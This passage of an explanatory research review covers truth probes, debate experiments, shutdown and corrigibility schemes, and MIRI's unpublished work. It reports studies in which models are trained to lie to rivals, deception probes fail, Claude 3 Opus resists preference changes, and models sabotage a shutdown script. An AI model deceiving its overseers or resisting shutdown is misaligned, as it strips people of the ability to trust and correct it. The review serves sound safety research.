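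These results support Christiano and colleagues' suspicion that consistency checks alone could never establish the truth, at least for the simplest check. But that check is easier to defeat than the schemes in ARC's report, which also train the reporter on correct labels. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments. This is expected, because Alice's opinions were often wrong in the training data, so the labels ruled out a probe that copied her. ARC's human simulator is harder to rule out because it never makes a mistake in training.

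Later methods have the same weakness. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for a set of labels that is coherent as a whole according to a model. The paper tested the method's limits with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, asking a 70-billion-parameter Llama model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

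Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran a broader test on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They included methods that use no labels and "easy-to-hard" probes, which learn from labelled easy questions and are a small-scale version of ARC's first strategy. In one test, they added an irrelevant feature to one of the solutions to a school maths problem, and the methods had to pick the correct solution. When the feature was a character's agreement, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. A character's opinion was therefore still the most distracting of the three features, though it reduced accuracy less than in 2023.

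Results on political statements were worse. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the speaker's politics better than the facts. The exceptions were ensembles, which combine the scores of many probes.

Canavan and colleagues also trained the methods on sequences of computer commands that were nearly all safe, then tested whether they could detect malicious ones. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen safe sequence above a randomly chosen malicious one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method scored above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which had learned only from comparisons of numbers and scored 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller one. In a third test, the methods gave political opinions, which have no right answer, about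 the same confidence as arithmetic.

Compared with the banana experiment, this is better evidence that probes pick up whatever is most prominent in a model. It is less relevant to the human simulator, because the experimenters had picked out the misleading features and could measure them. It also doesn't test ARC's emergency plan, which was to reject a course of action if any one of many reporters objects. Canavan and colleagues' ensembles average the scores or take something like a vote, so the other probes could outvote a single honest one.

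### When two answers fit the same labels

ARC's opening counterexample depends on labels that an honest reporter and a dishonest one both fit perfectly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built this ambiguity into real models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" did. In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78. They made 96 quirky models from eight base models and 12 datasets.

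They then trained probes on Alice's prompts alone, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn either. The two differ on Bob's prompts, so testing a probe there shows which one it learned.

Mostly, it was the correct answer. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The calculation was:

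gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor was a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which scored 0.53 against the truth. The ceiling was a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts, which scored 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. Mallen and colleagues found that more capable base models gave better results, at least between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. ARC's argument about complexity predicts that translation eventually gets harder as models grow, but these results showed no sign of that.

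The bad reporter did appear in some cases. Probes on a model's later layers sometimes copied its output, so the good results depend on reading an earlier layer. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer using only Alice's prompts, as a developer would have to. CCS recovered only 15% of the gap when they used it as intended, on all the unlabelled data, compared with 54% when they trained it on Alice's easy questions.

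They also tried a simple form of anomaly detection, the approach that ARC turned to after its contest. They trained a detector only on the usual pattern of probe outputs for Alice's easy questions, and it flagged anything that departed from that pattern. The best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than ARC's in two ways. Mallen and colleagues had trained the models on correct answers in Alice's contexts, including the hard ones, so training directly encouraged each model to represent the truth. The questions were also about things like addition, which need no translation between a model's concepts and people's. This second difference is hard to avoid, because a direct test of the human simulator would need questions that a model can answer and human experts can't. As Mallen and colleagues explain,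 experimenters can't measure progress on such questions because they wouldn't know the right answers either.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) contains the closest match so far to ARC's ambiguity. In each trial of the paper's game, a language model receives a secret bit, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is rewarded for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

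| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the truth is also the answer the game rewards, so a probe trained only on those trials gets the same labels whichever of the two the trainer means. Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model until it lied to the rival in every trial tested. On the rival trials, a final-layer probe trained only on ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006, which means its ranking was almost completely reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the truth was still in the activations.

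Two other models did better. They learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. One was a Llama with 8 billion parameters. When Jayabahu trained the same base model with a different step size and batch size, it learned to lie consistently and its probe scored 0.056. ARC had said only that it wasn't obvious which reporter training would find. In this game, that depends on details such as step size and batch size, which nobody would choose with honesty in mind.

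Jayabahu also compared two probes on the same set of prompts to a Llama model. Both scored perfectly on the held-out ally trials, but on the rival trials the first scored 0.986 and the second 0.080. A developer who could check only the ally trials would have had no reason to prefer the first.

This confirms that the ambiguity in the labels can matter in a trained model. The bad probe isn't a human simulator, though, because it tracks what the model is supposed to say, not what a person would believe. The game is tiny, and the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may just read a copy of it. When Jayabahu made the models work out the bit, none of them lied reliably. The repair would not help ARC either, since it requires correct labels for the cases that fool people. Reading an earlier layer might help, as it did with the quirky models. In the models Jayabahu plotted layer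 by layer, the ally-trained probes that failed at the last layer were perfect at earlier layers.

The result also affects how to interpret other failures. Jayabahu cites 2026 work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average score of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after further training of the models. A score below 0.5 could come from a model that has learned to hide the truth or from a probe that never measured it, though Jayabahu hasn't shown that the second explanation applies here.

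Other recent results with probes are more favourable, but the tests were easier. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise reasonably well from limited labels. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese models that censor certain topics, so the experimenters did not have to create the concealment. People already know what these models leave out, so the test lacks the gap in understanding that ARC worries about. To check their method, the experimenters first repeated an earlier experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model playing deceptive roles. Their probe scored 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive answers at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones.

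### Debates between language models

The obfuscated arguments described in 2020 came from debate trials with people. To observe one in trained models, experimenters would need both debaters that have learned to win and questions whose arguments are too long for either debater to check. Most debate experiments have measured only the judge's accuracy.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, summarises the early results of debate experiments. Short debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in 2022. In 2023, debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, researchers trained language models by having them debate themselves on questions about a text, and this raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

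Much of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from giving the debaters a text that the judge can't see. Without that advantage, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. A hidden text helps the honest debater, who can often settle a dispute by quoting the right passage, but no such passage exists for an obfuscated argument. A modest average gain on such questions is consistent with obfuscation being rare, but also with debaters not needing it or being too weak to attempt it.

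Two more recent experiments bear on whether honesty is the better way to win a debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when they defended positions they agreed with. The paper presents this as support for the idea behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But arguing for the opposite side sometimes led models to produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments, which is a little worrying because an obfuscated argument would also look elaborate and well made. The finding concerns persuasion, though, and a persuasive argument can still contain an error that a good opponent would find.

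The second experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), compares human judges with weaker AI models. Two AI debaters defend opposite statements for three rounds. They are instructed to treat winning as the primary objective and never to concede, so one may have to defend a falsehood to the end. Debate helped the human judges correct themselves but did not help the weaker models. If this holds up, experiments that use a weak model in place of a person may underestimate how much debate helps people. The experiment is still an easier test than the 2020 trials, because three rounds with a word limit leave little room for an argument that is too long to check, and instructions to win are a weaker incentive than training.

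Much of the theory has not been tested on trained models. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that the number of checks a judge must make grows only logarithmically, but its proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper lists as an open question whether debates between actual language models behave this way.

Barnes and Christiano's example of the large number N suggests an experiment in which one model is trained to argue that N is prime and another to refute it, with a judge that checks a single step. This test would be more direct because the experimenters would know the right answer even if neither debater could find the factors. If the first model learned the splitting trick and won more often as training went on, that would be an obfuscated argument in a trained model.

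## Which failed attempts were never published?

Every counterexample discussed so far is public, though some appear only in forum posts. Researchers also abandon schemes without telling anyone outside their group, and nobody can count those attempts directly. But two prize contests and one research institute have disclosed enough about their unpublished work to give a rough idea of what is missing.

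### Contest entries

Roughly 20 of the 197 proposals in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest on latent knowledge fall outside the families that ARC described. ARC said it would not post all the submissions and encouraged authors to post their own as a link, a comment or a separate post, so whether outsiders can read a particular proposal depends largely on whether its author posted it.

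A reader whose idea resembles a proposal in one of the families can at least look up the counterexample to it. The details of individual proposals are harder to recover. For example, most of the proposals to limit how much of the predictor the reporter reads had other ingredients that needed a more complicated counterexample, and ARC doesn't go through them in its account of that family.

A later contest, the AI Alignment Awards, published less. It covered corrigibility and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one elsewhere. It received 118 submissions. Seven won prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, and the organisers published summaries of those seven, each with a judge's comment, and put the full texts on the contest's website. Another five entries received $1,000 each. The announcement gives no information about the other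 106.

A contest naturally publishes the entries its judges liked best, which is a poor way to collect failures. One of the winners was a negative result, though. Maximilian Snyder considered two conditions that seem desirable in an agent with an off switch:

1. If two actions make a shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
2. If one action has the higher expected utility when somebody presses the button, and also when nobody does, the agent prefers it.

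The second condition stops the agent from paying to change the chance of a press. Snyder proved that no agent can satisfy both without preferring things in a circle. These made-up numbers show why:

| Action | Chance of a press | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

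The agent prefers A to B and C to D by the first condition, and B to C and D to A by the second, so its preferences form a cycle.

Nate Soares, who judged the entry, expected it to be useful for analysing other proposals, since none of them can meet both conditions. If any of the 106 undescribed entries tried to meet both, Snyder's proof shows why they failed.

### MIRI's private research

The largest documented gap is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares was executive director. In 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning most results would stay internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. AI researchers routinely posted their papers online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's policy the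 most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness.

The policy covered a programme MIRI began in 2017. *2018 Update* (Nate Soares, 2018) described its general aims but gave no technical details. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimisation that could replace gradient descent and would be transparent from the start. It also wanted to find parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell. None of them expected the research to fail soon, and some hoped it would eventually make it possible to work on every basic alignment problem.

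Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

These explanations have very different consequences for anyone considering a similar project. Another group could try again if MIRI carried out a good plan badly, but if the theory was wrong, there may be a counterexample that would save the next group several years. Soares also said that MIRI was moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive, which is a reason to stop even if the theory is sound. Many of the staff still had some hope for the theory, and a few stayed on to try to rescue the project.

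The programme had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, though that included other research and the cost of relocating staff during the pandemic. Most of the other research was private too, and MIRI warned that its published work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so its papers are not a reliable record of which of its ideas failed.

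MIRI continued to support the programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, then shifted its main effort to policy and public communication in 2023. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked which past projects had been justifiable failures. An employee, speaking personally, named an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021, which they considered the right bet even though it produced "(essentially) nothing". It isn't clear whether this was the end of the 2017 programme or something else. The employee concluded that projects need an owner with a clear vision, and that small, clear projects succeed more often than large, vague ones. The employee admitted that these lessons felt "sort of useless", and they wouldn't help anyone choose between two alignment schemes.

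### A year of abandoned ideas

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) gives a fuller account of a smaller MIRI project. It describes a year on a team that grew from three people to six, with Soares as an occasional mentor. The team hoped for fundamental insights into how an ideal goal-directed mind would think. They usually examined a problem, found it intractable or not what they really wanted, and dropped it after a few days to a few months.

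Kwa names two difficulties that "killed a bunch of proposals". One is reflection, because an agent that can think about its own thinking might rewrite its concepts in a more efficient language, or invent a new branch of moral philosophy and change its priorities. The other is ensuring that the system's concepts keep the meanings its developers intend, which is close to the ontology mismatch in ARC's report. Kwa doesn't describe the proposals, so nobody else can check whether these difficulties made the proposals fail.

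In the comments on the dialogue, a reader asked for a complete list of the problems that reflection causes. A team member replied that they had started a big list but moved away from it. The team member was more worried that nobody understood the mathematical structure of reflection, if it has one.

Confidentiality also discouraged the team from sharing its work. As Kwa understood the arrangement, members could share their own ideas, but anything that came from Soares stayed inside the project unless he approved. Because the project's purpose was to learn how Soares thinks, it was hard to say which ideas were whose, and the team would have needed a long conversation about the source of each insight before sharing anything. Soares later said that he had made the agreement with one member, Vivek Hebbar, and that the others owed confidentiality to Hebbar's judgment, not to Soares. He thought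 he had tried to tell them this, perhaps unsuccessfully. The team may therefore have withheld some work because of a misunderstanding.

The team feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up the development of more powerful AI. One member later gave some very rough odds. There was perhaps a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful for building AI. If it was, the chance of its spreading was about 15% if the team was careful, and 50% if the team talked to many people but didn't publish:

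Careful: 0.15 × 0.15 = about 2%

Talking widely: 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%

Earlier, the same person would have estimated a 45% chance of usefulness, which triples both results. Even a fairly small risk mattered because the team was inexperienced and unlikely to succeed. If sharing ideas was equally risky whether or not the project worked, the project could easily do more harm than good.

By the end of the year, Kwa was less worried about sharing most things, because the team had produced nothing impressive. Kwa also thought they had been too cautious. When they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if Shlegeris had raised them sooner. He mainly argued that the team should not expect easy discoveries, because its ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists.

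### Why researchers keep failures to themselves

Of its reasons for not publishing, MIRI explained secrecy most fully. Soares thought a theory of alignment might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates upper and lower bounds instead of a single number. Interval arithmetic guards against rounding errors but doesn't make anything faster, so a theory like it would be safe to publish. Or the theory might be like probability theory, which can't by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance which kind of insight a researcher had found, so MIRI should delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

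He also said this worry made researchers hold back from having ideas at all. When MIRI set up closed retreats and rooms where everybody knew nothing would be shared, people reported they could think more freely.

This argument also applies to failed work, though less strongly. A scheme can fail at alignment and still contain a good idea about optimisation, and MIRI was trying to find an alternative to gradient descent. Researchers also have little reason to spend time deciding which parts of an abandoned scheme are safe to publish.

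Lack of time delays the publication of even good results. Soares mentioned that he had stumbled across a solution to one of the problems in MIRI's published research agenda, and wrote that the paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." He was putting little time into papers because MIRI expected to make faster progress by doing new research than by explaining what it had already found.

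Some failures also go unpublished because no venue suits them. Soares complained that AI has nowhere for a researcher to report having become a little less confused about something. Such a result usually sounds obvious once stated, so it is hard to present as an achievement. Experiments with disappointing results, such as the early trials of short debates, are easier to write up than three months of work on a question that turns out to be badly posed. After talking to dozens of people at a large machine-learning conference, Kwa thought that the average author there would respond to an intractable problem by switching to something that would yield a paper.

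There is less direct evidence about reputation. Kwa wrote the dialogue to start a discussion of questions such as how secrecy slows research, and was sad that most of the comments were about Soares's effect on the people around him. That response could easily put off others thinking of writing about a failed project. Organisations also have donors to consider. The reader who asked MIRI about its failures wanted to know whether its team was competent to carry out future projects. A frank answer might lose a donation, but so could silence, which the same reader called a poor strategy for raising money from the public.

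The MIRI employee denied that complete lists of projects and budgets were lacking because of secrecy. MIRI wanted to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without having to justify every one, so it was looking for donors who would accept that.

### Would the missing failures teach much?

Many failed attempts probably go unpublished, some because they are so small that nobody would think of publishing them. One researcher recalled spending perhaps five hours in meetings at the Center for Human-Compatible AI trying to define corrigibility, "to no avail", and said the notes were not public. The researcher did not think a few hours of failure were much evidence that the problem is hard.

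Larger attempts may also teach readers little. Kwa felt that the team had learned very little from the directions it abandoned, so a reader of its notes would presumably learn even less. The failures may also duplicate published ones. Kwa had joined partly in the hope that Soares understood ways for alignment to fail that everyone else was neglecting, but ARC was already thinking about them. Many people who entered the contest on latent knowledge had similar ideas, which also suggests duplication.

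Soares made a more general version of this argument in 2018. The physicist Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on his experiments in electricity and magnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed their content in a few equations. Maxwell needed to read the notes, but most scientists could wait for the equations. Soares thought that outsiders would likewise gain little from MIRI's half-formed thoughts and should wait until it had something clearer. This assumes that a clear version eventually arrives, but when a project fails, there may never be one, and only the notes are left.

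MIRI also may not have lost much outside criticism by keeping its work secret. One forum commenter argued that few people had checked its work even when it was open. The outsiders who did engage mostly said they couldn't see why it would succeed, which is much less useful than showing how it would fail. Soares, however, expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including the loss of feedback from other scientists and the risk that somebody else would waste time rediscovering what MIRI had found. Kwa's conversation with Shlegeris suggests that the right critic can sometimes help quickly.

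The undescribed contest entries are probably a modest loss, at least for ARC's contest, where most of them belong to a family with a published counterexample. The value of the missing material from MIRI's 2017 programme is much harder to judge. Soares could not say whether the theory was at fault, and outsiders can't investigate because they don't know what the theory was. If it did contain a mistake, another group looking for an alternative to gradient descent could repeat it without any way of finding out.

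## Do human researchers find and use the record?

A published counterexample saves work only if people who have the same idea find it. In autumn 2025, someone on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers share their work, reinvented utility indifference in a few minutes and learned of the idea's history only after posting it.

### A scheme reinvented in minutes

On 30 September 2025, LessWrong user Raemon posted *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. Most of the post reproduces online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger of superhuman AI. One passage, *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, describes MIRI's search for an agent that would let people press a button to switch it from one utility function to another. The passage is written as a conversation with a computer scientist who keeps suggesting fixes. The last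 suggestion is a placeholder, "some other clever idea", followed by a sentence on how that idea fails and the words "And so on."

One commenter tried to fill the gap with an idea they had within seconds. They looked for faults in it for a few minutes, found none, and wrote a post. A reader called Abram suggested comparing the idea with Armstrong's old papers on corrigibility. The commenter found that it was very similar to utility indifference, with a known tweak to stop the agent from managing the news, and removed the post because it wasn't new work. The next day they described the idea again in a comment under Raemon's post.

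In the commenter's example, Bob is walking to Tower Bridge in London and will earn £1 for each minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, even by accident, Bob must go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. The device calculates how long he would take to reach each place and adjusts his pay so that he neither gains nor loses from the change. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, it adds £10.

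Let m be the number of minutes until midnight when somebody presses the button, b Bob's travel time to the bridge and c his travel time to the cathedral. After a press, he earns:

(m − c) + (c − b) = m − b

This is what he would have earned anyway, so he has no reason to press the button or guard it. He also can't gain by arranging for a press whenever he gets stuck in traffic, because the device accounts for the traffic.

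The commenter then gives Bob the choice of a route that passes close to both places but takes one minute longer to the bridge. Suppose an hour is left when Alice presses the button (the travel times are made up):

| | Direct route | Route near both |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to the bridge | 20 | 21 |
| Minutes to the cathedral | 30 | 12 |
| Bob's pay if nobody presses | £40 | £39 |
| Bob's pay if Alice presses | £40 | £39 |

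Bob takes the direct route, even though the other route would get him to the cathedral 18 minutes sooner if Alice changed her mind. The commenter cites this as a sign of how thoroughly indifferent Bob is. Soares and colleagues had already identified the same behaviour as a flaw in 2015, in a construction agent that left out the command to stop its machines.

The commenter still thought the scheme "fully solves the narrow problem" of switching goals without giving the AI a reason to control the button, and wondered why the book treats that problem as open. But the passage in the book's online material also requires the AI to preserve the code that makes the switch and to install the same button on any robots it builds. If Bob sent a robot ahead of him, he would not spend one second fitting it with a receiver. The commenter had found the original scheme but either missed the counterexample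 or did not think it counted.

A reader of Raemon's post would not have found Armstrong's work sooner because the reproduced material never uses the phrase "utility indifference", which left the reader with no term to search for. A reader who knew the phrase could have found the flaw on Arbital.

Another comment in the thread may involve a similar overlap. The commenter asks what Yudkowsky or Soares would think of a shutdown proposal by John Wentworth that uses causal interventions instead of conditional probabilities. As described, the proposal resembles one by Olah and Taylor, for which Taylor published two counterexamples in 2016. The commenter doesn't mention the counterexamples, and it isn't clear whether they apply to Wentworth's version.

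Bob lost at most about a day to the duplication. Some researchers would recommend rediscovery as an exercise. One suggested at a 2018 MIRI social event that a group try to work out corrigibility in two hours, and thinks more people should attempt this. Rediscovery wastes more time when nobody like Abram reads the result.

### What do MIRI's failures prove?

Other commenters argued about what MIRI's failed attempts are worth as evidence. MIRI had run workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody came up with a really good idea. According to Raemon, who worked on the book's website, a draft of the online material said that the technical intuitions gained in this process were the real reason MIRI was especially confident that the problem is hard. Raemon thought the book should have included this sentence and admitted that such confidence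 looks strange from outside.

MIRI argues that if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix their mistakes, a simple version of it ought to appear in simple models. Difficulties in those models therefore suggest difficulties in real systems, where the extra complications won't help. A footnote compares this to physics, where someone who can't model a perfect sphere rolling down a perfectly smooth slope will have even more trouble with real objects. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that people have worked on the subject far less hard than on string theory, and does not claim that it is exhausted.

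The authors also wish they had called it the "preference-learning problem". The button stands for one yes-or-no answer that the agent should learn from people. They wanted an agent that would not remove the mechanism it learns through, manipulate the people giving the answer, or predict what it would end up learning and then ignore those people's objections. An agent that can't safely learn one answer is unlikely to learn human values safely.

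Critics in the thread replied that the 2015 paper considers only expected-utility maximizers, agents that satisfy the von Neumann and Morgenstern (VNM) axioms. These axioms require, among other things, that an agent can compare any two options. One commenter thought the arguments for this restriction were weak. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* similarly treats the paper as evidence that it is hard to get the right behaviour out of *any* expected-utility maximizer. It argues that an agent which turns down every chance to spend resources on moving the button must have incomplete preferences. On this reading, researchers can use MIRI's failures to identify which assumption to drop. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) also says that theorems about the difficulty of the problem can guide the search for a solution.

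Another commenter called VNM rationality a dead end because the axioms describe people, states, companies and language models badly. Evolution has optimised animals for a very long time, but they are not much like VNM agents, partly because computation takes resources. A defender answered that the axioms are still the best theory of rational agents available, and compared rejecting their conclusions to rejecting the predictions of Newton's theory of gravity because the theory has flaws. But physicists know where Newton's theory fails, whereas nobody has a similar rule for when an intelligent agent will behave as the axioms require.

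MIRI's defenders argue more convincingly that a very capable agent might change itself into something closer to a VNM agent. An agent that violates the VNM axioms can be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave it poorer. It would have a reason to remove this vulnerability even if its developers preferred to leave it in place. A critic replied that developers could probably train an agent not to do this, and would want to, because an agent with preferences about everything might try to settle the Israeli–Palestinian conflict when asked only to code a website.

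The most useful criticism came from a commenter who had read most of MIRI's public material on the subject and had talked to Soares. The commenter compared MIRI's inference to an old worry about neural networks. By classical theory's measure of how flexible a family of models is, large networks should have memorised their training data and failed on anything new. They often work well, because the theory left out something important. If research on corrigibility were advanced enough to support the book's claim, the commenter would expect about 20 papers like Armstrong's and the one by Soares and colleagues. Each would examine a different setting, weaken some assumptions, prove what is impossible and set out every way of evading the proof.

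A few such papers exist, including Thornley's theorems and *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, but there are far fewer than 20. MIRI's account of the workshops does not list what the participants proposed or how each idea failed, so an outsider can't tell whether they examined many different settings or kept returning to one. The public record therefore supports confidence that simple ways of combining two utility functions fail, but it gives much less support to the broader claim that any capable AI will be hard to correct. MIRI's intuitions about that claim may be right, but other people can't check them.

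People in the thread also disagreed about experiments. The book's material cites a 2024 result in which the language model Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed. According to that material, well-informed people were already predicting this in the 2000s. A critic replied that in a follow-up study, differences in ability mostly did not explain why only some models behaved this way. The critic also mentioned a Palisade Research test in which models sabotaged a shutdown script. Neel Nanda investigated the test and reported that the resistance disappeared once the prompt told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. A Palisade employee called this summary badly oversimplified, because models sometimes still resisted after explicit instructions, and did so more often when the instructions were in the developer's prompt instead of the user's.

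These experiments measure how often current models resist, not whether anyone can design an agent that never has a reason to resist. Getting a model to stop resisting by giving it a clearer prompt doesn't fix any of the schemes that failed in 2015.

MIRI had reacted little to a newer proposal by Max Harms, who suggests making corrigibility an AI's only goal so that it has no other goal to protect. Peter McCluskey thought that this discredited most of MIRI's confidence and asked why so few people had responded. Harms was more cautious. He answered that a corrigible agent may be possible without a major theoretical breakthrough, but only if he is broadly right, he has missed no big complications, and the pull towards corrigibility is stronger in practice than the pressure against it. He would not bet his career on this, "much less the world". He supposed that Soares and Yudkowsky had not discussed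 his work because they were busy with the book and did not find his arguments compelling enough.

### What readers took from the ELK report

ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge reached its readers much more directly. A participant in the contest, who had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, later reviewed the report's effect on them and on researchers nearby. They guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it, and quite plausibly 500. In January and February 2022 it was one of the main topics of conversation among alignment researchers in Berkeley, who discussed strategies over lunch and dinner and held weekend retreats about them. The reviewer persuaded a friend to come to Berkeley to work on the problem together, and the friend later became a research resident at Anthropic.

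The reviewer got most of the value from watching the builder–breaker game. Seeing plausible strategies fail round after round taught them more about why alignment is hard than a general explanation would have. The reviewer does not mention anyone using the list of counterexamples to check a new idea, possibly because the review is mainly about the report's effect on newcomers.

The reviewer also complained that the report was long and dense, and read like a paper without an introduction or a discussion section. Many people could not tell how it fitted into a wider plan. They asked whether a solution to ELK would solve the whole alignment problem, how anyone would get the predictor, and whether the reporter would have to be superintelligent too. Christiano answered some of these questions in comments after the report came out, and Soares posted seven and nine months later about whether the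 problem touches the core of alignment. The reviewer thought this debate would have been faster and included more people if ARC had stated its positions clearly at the start.

The reviewer also wasn't persuaded by the worst-case standard, and would have preferred to rank strategies by how much they reduce the chance of disaster. ARC's report doesn't give readers the information to do this.

The reviewer had some sympathy with the worry that the shared enthusiasm reduced independent thinking. ARC was surprised by how similar the contest entries were, which fits that worry.

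### How usable are the original pages?

Someone with a new idea needs to know exactly what an earlier scheme was, what broke it, and whether anyone has repaired it since. The table gives this report's own ratings of the original documents on six criteria. For ELK, it covers the 2021 report; for utility indifference, Armstrong's 2010 report and the 2015 paper; and for debate, the 2018 paper and the 2020 post on obfuscated arguments.

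| Criterion | ELK | Utility indifference | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme stated exactly | Partly: in words, with some details left open | Yes: as a formula | Mostly: the basic game is exact, later rules are in words |
| Test case reproducible | Partly: detailed stories, but nothing to run | Yes, in the 2015 paper | Partly: the prime-number example is, the physics debates depend on the people |
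| Assumptions explicit | Yes: stated round by round | Yes | Yes |
| Patches listed | Yes, up to 2021 | Partly | Yes, up to 2020 |
| Later results linked | Partly: ARC put them in separate posts | No | Partly: the forum lists posts that link back |
| Address stable | Partly: an online document its owners can edit | Partly: the institute behind the 2010 report has closed | Yes |

Utility indifference does best on precision. Armstrong's report begins with a person whose finger is on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. Armstrong wants the AI not to care whether the explosives go off, and makes it indifferent to a chance event that triggers them. The definition fits on a few lines and the proofs are short enough for a reader to correct small slips. (In one place, the report gives a probability as p − 1 where it should be 1 − p.)

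In the 2010 report, Armstrong also says he would prefer to use the method with an event like a quantum measurement, because its probability stays constant. If the AI could work out beforehand that the event was certain to happen, the correction would involve dividing zero by zero. The compensation already depends on everything that happened before the event, much as Alice's device accounts for the traffic.

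However, the 2010 report contains no counterexample. It warns that a self-improving AI might undermine the scheme, for instance by raising the value of defecting in situations the correction doesn't cover, and says that "great care must be used". A reader who stopped there would not learn about the machinery that nobody can stop, which is in the 2015 paper. That paper predates Thornley's theorems and other results from the following decade, and it cites a paper by Armstrong only as "forthcoming".

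Later discussion of the debate documents is easier to find because the 2020 post is on LessWrong, which automatically lists later posts that link to an older one. But a person who doesn't know that an idea is old won't link to the original, so their post won't be listed.

Like the 2015 paper, the ELK report presents its schemes and their counterexamples in one document, and it is the clearest of these documents about what each counterexample assumes. But its list of patches ends in 2021. Someone with a proposal similar to Sam Marks's idea about continuity would have to find ARC's later post on the contest to learn what defeats it.

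In all three cases, the record is good on what a researcher could write down at the time but worse on what someone would have had to add later. A reader with a good index could make up for that weakness.

### Collections of plans and objections

Arbital came close to providing such an index for utility indifference. Its page lists the proposals under separate headings, from the simplest combination of two goals to the causal version by Olah and Taylor, and describes the flaw in each. It separates problems that later proposals solved from problems they introduced. It also includes objections from readers. One reader complained that utility indifference treats a symptom, and that an AI should instead accept correction out of something like intellectual humility. The reader added that presenting indifference as one of the few concrete approaches presupposes that more natural ones don't work.

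But the page covers work only up to about 2016. It still describes researchers as trying to find out exactly what would happen with the causal version, and it cites a post on another forum only by its web address. In the 2025 thread, one commenter quoted an Arbital page without a link because the site seemed "largely broken". The text on utility indifference is still available on a mirror site.

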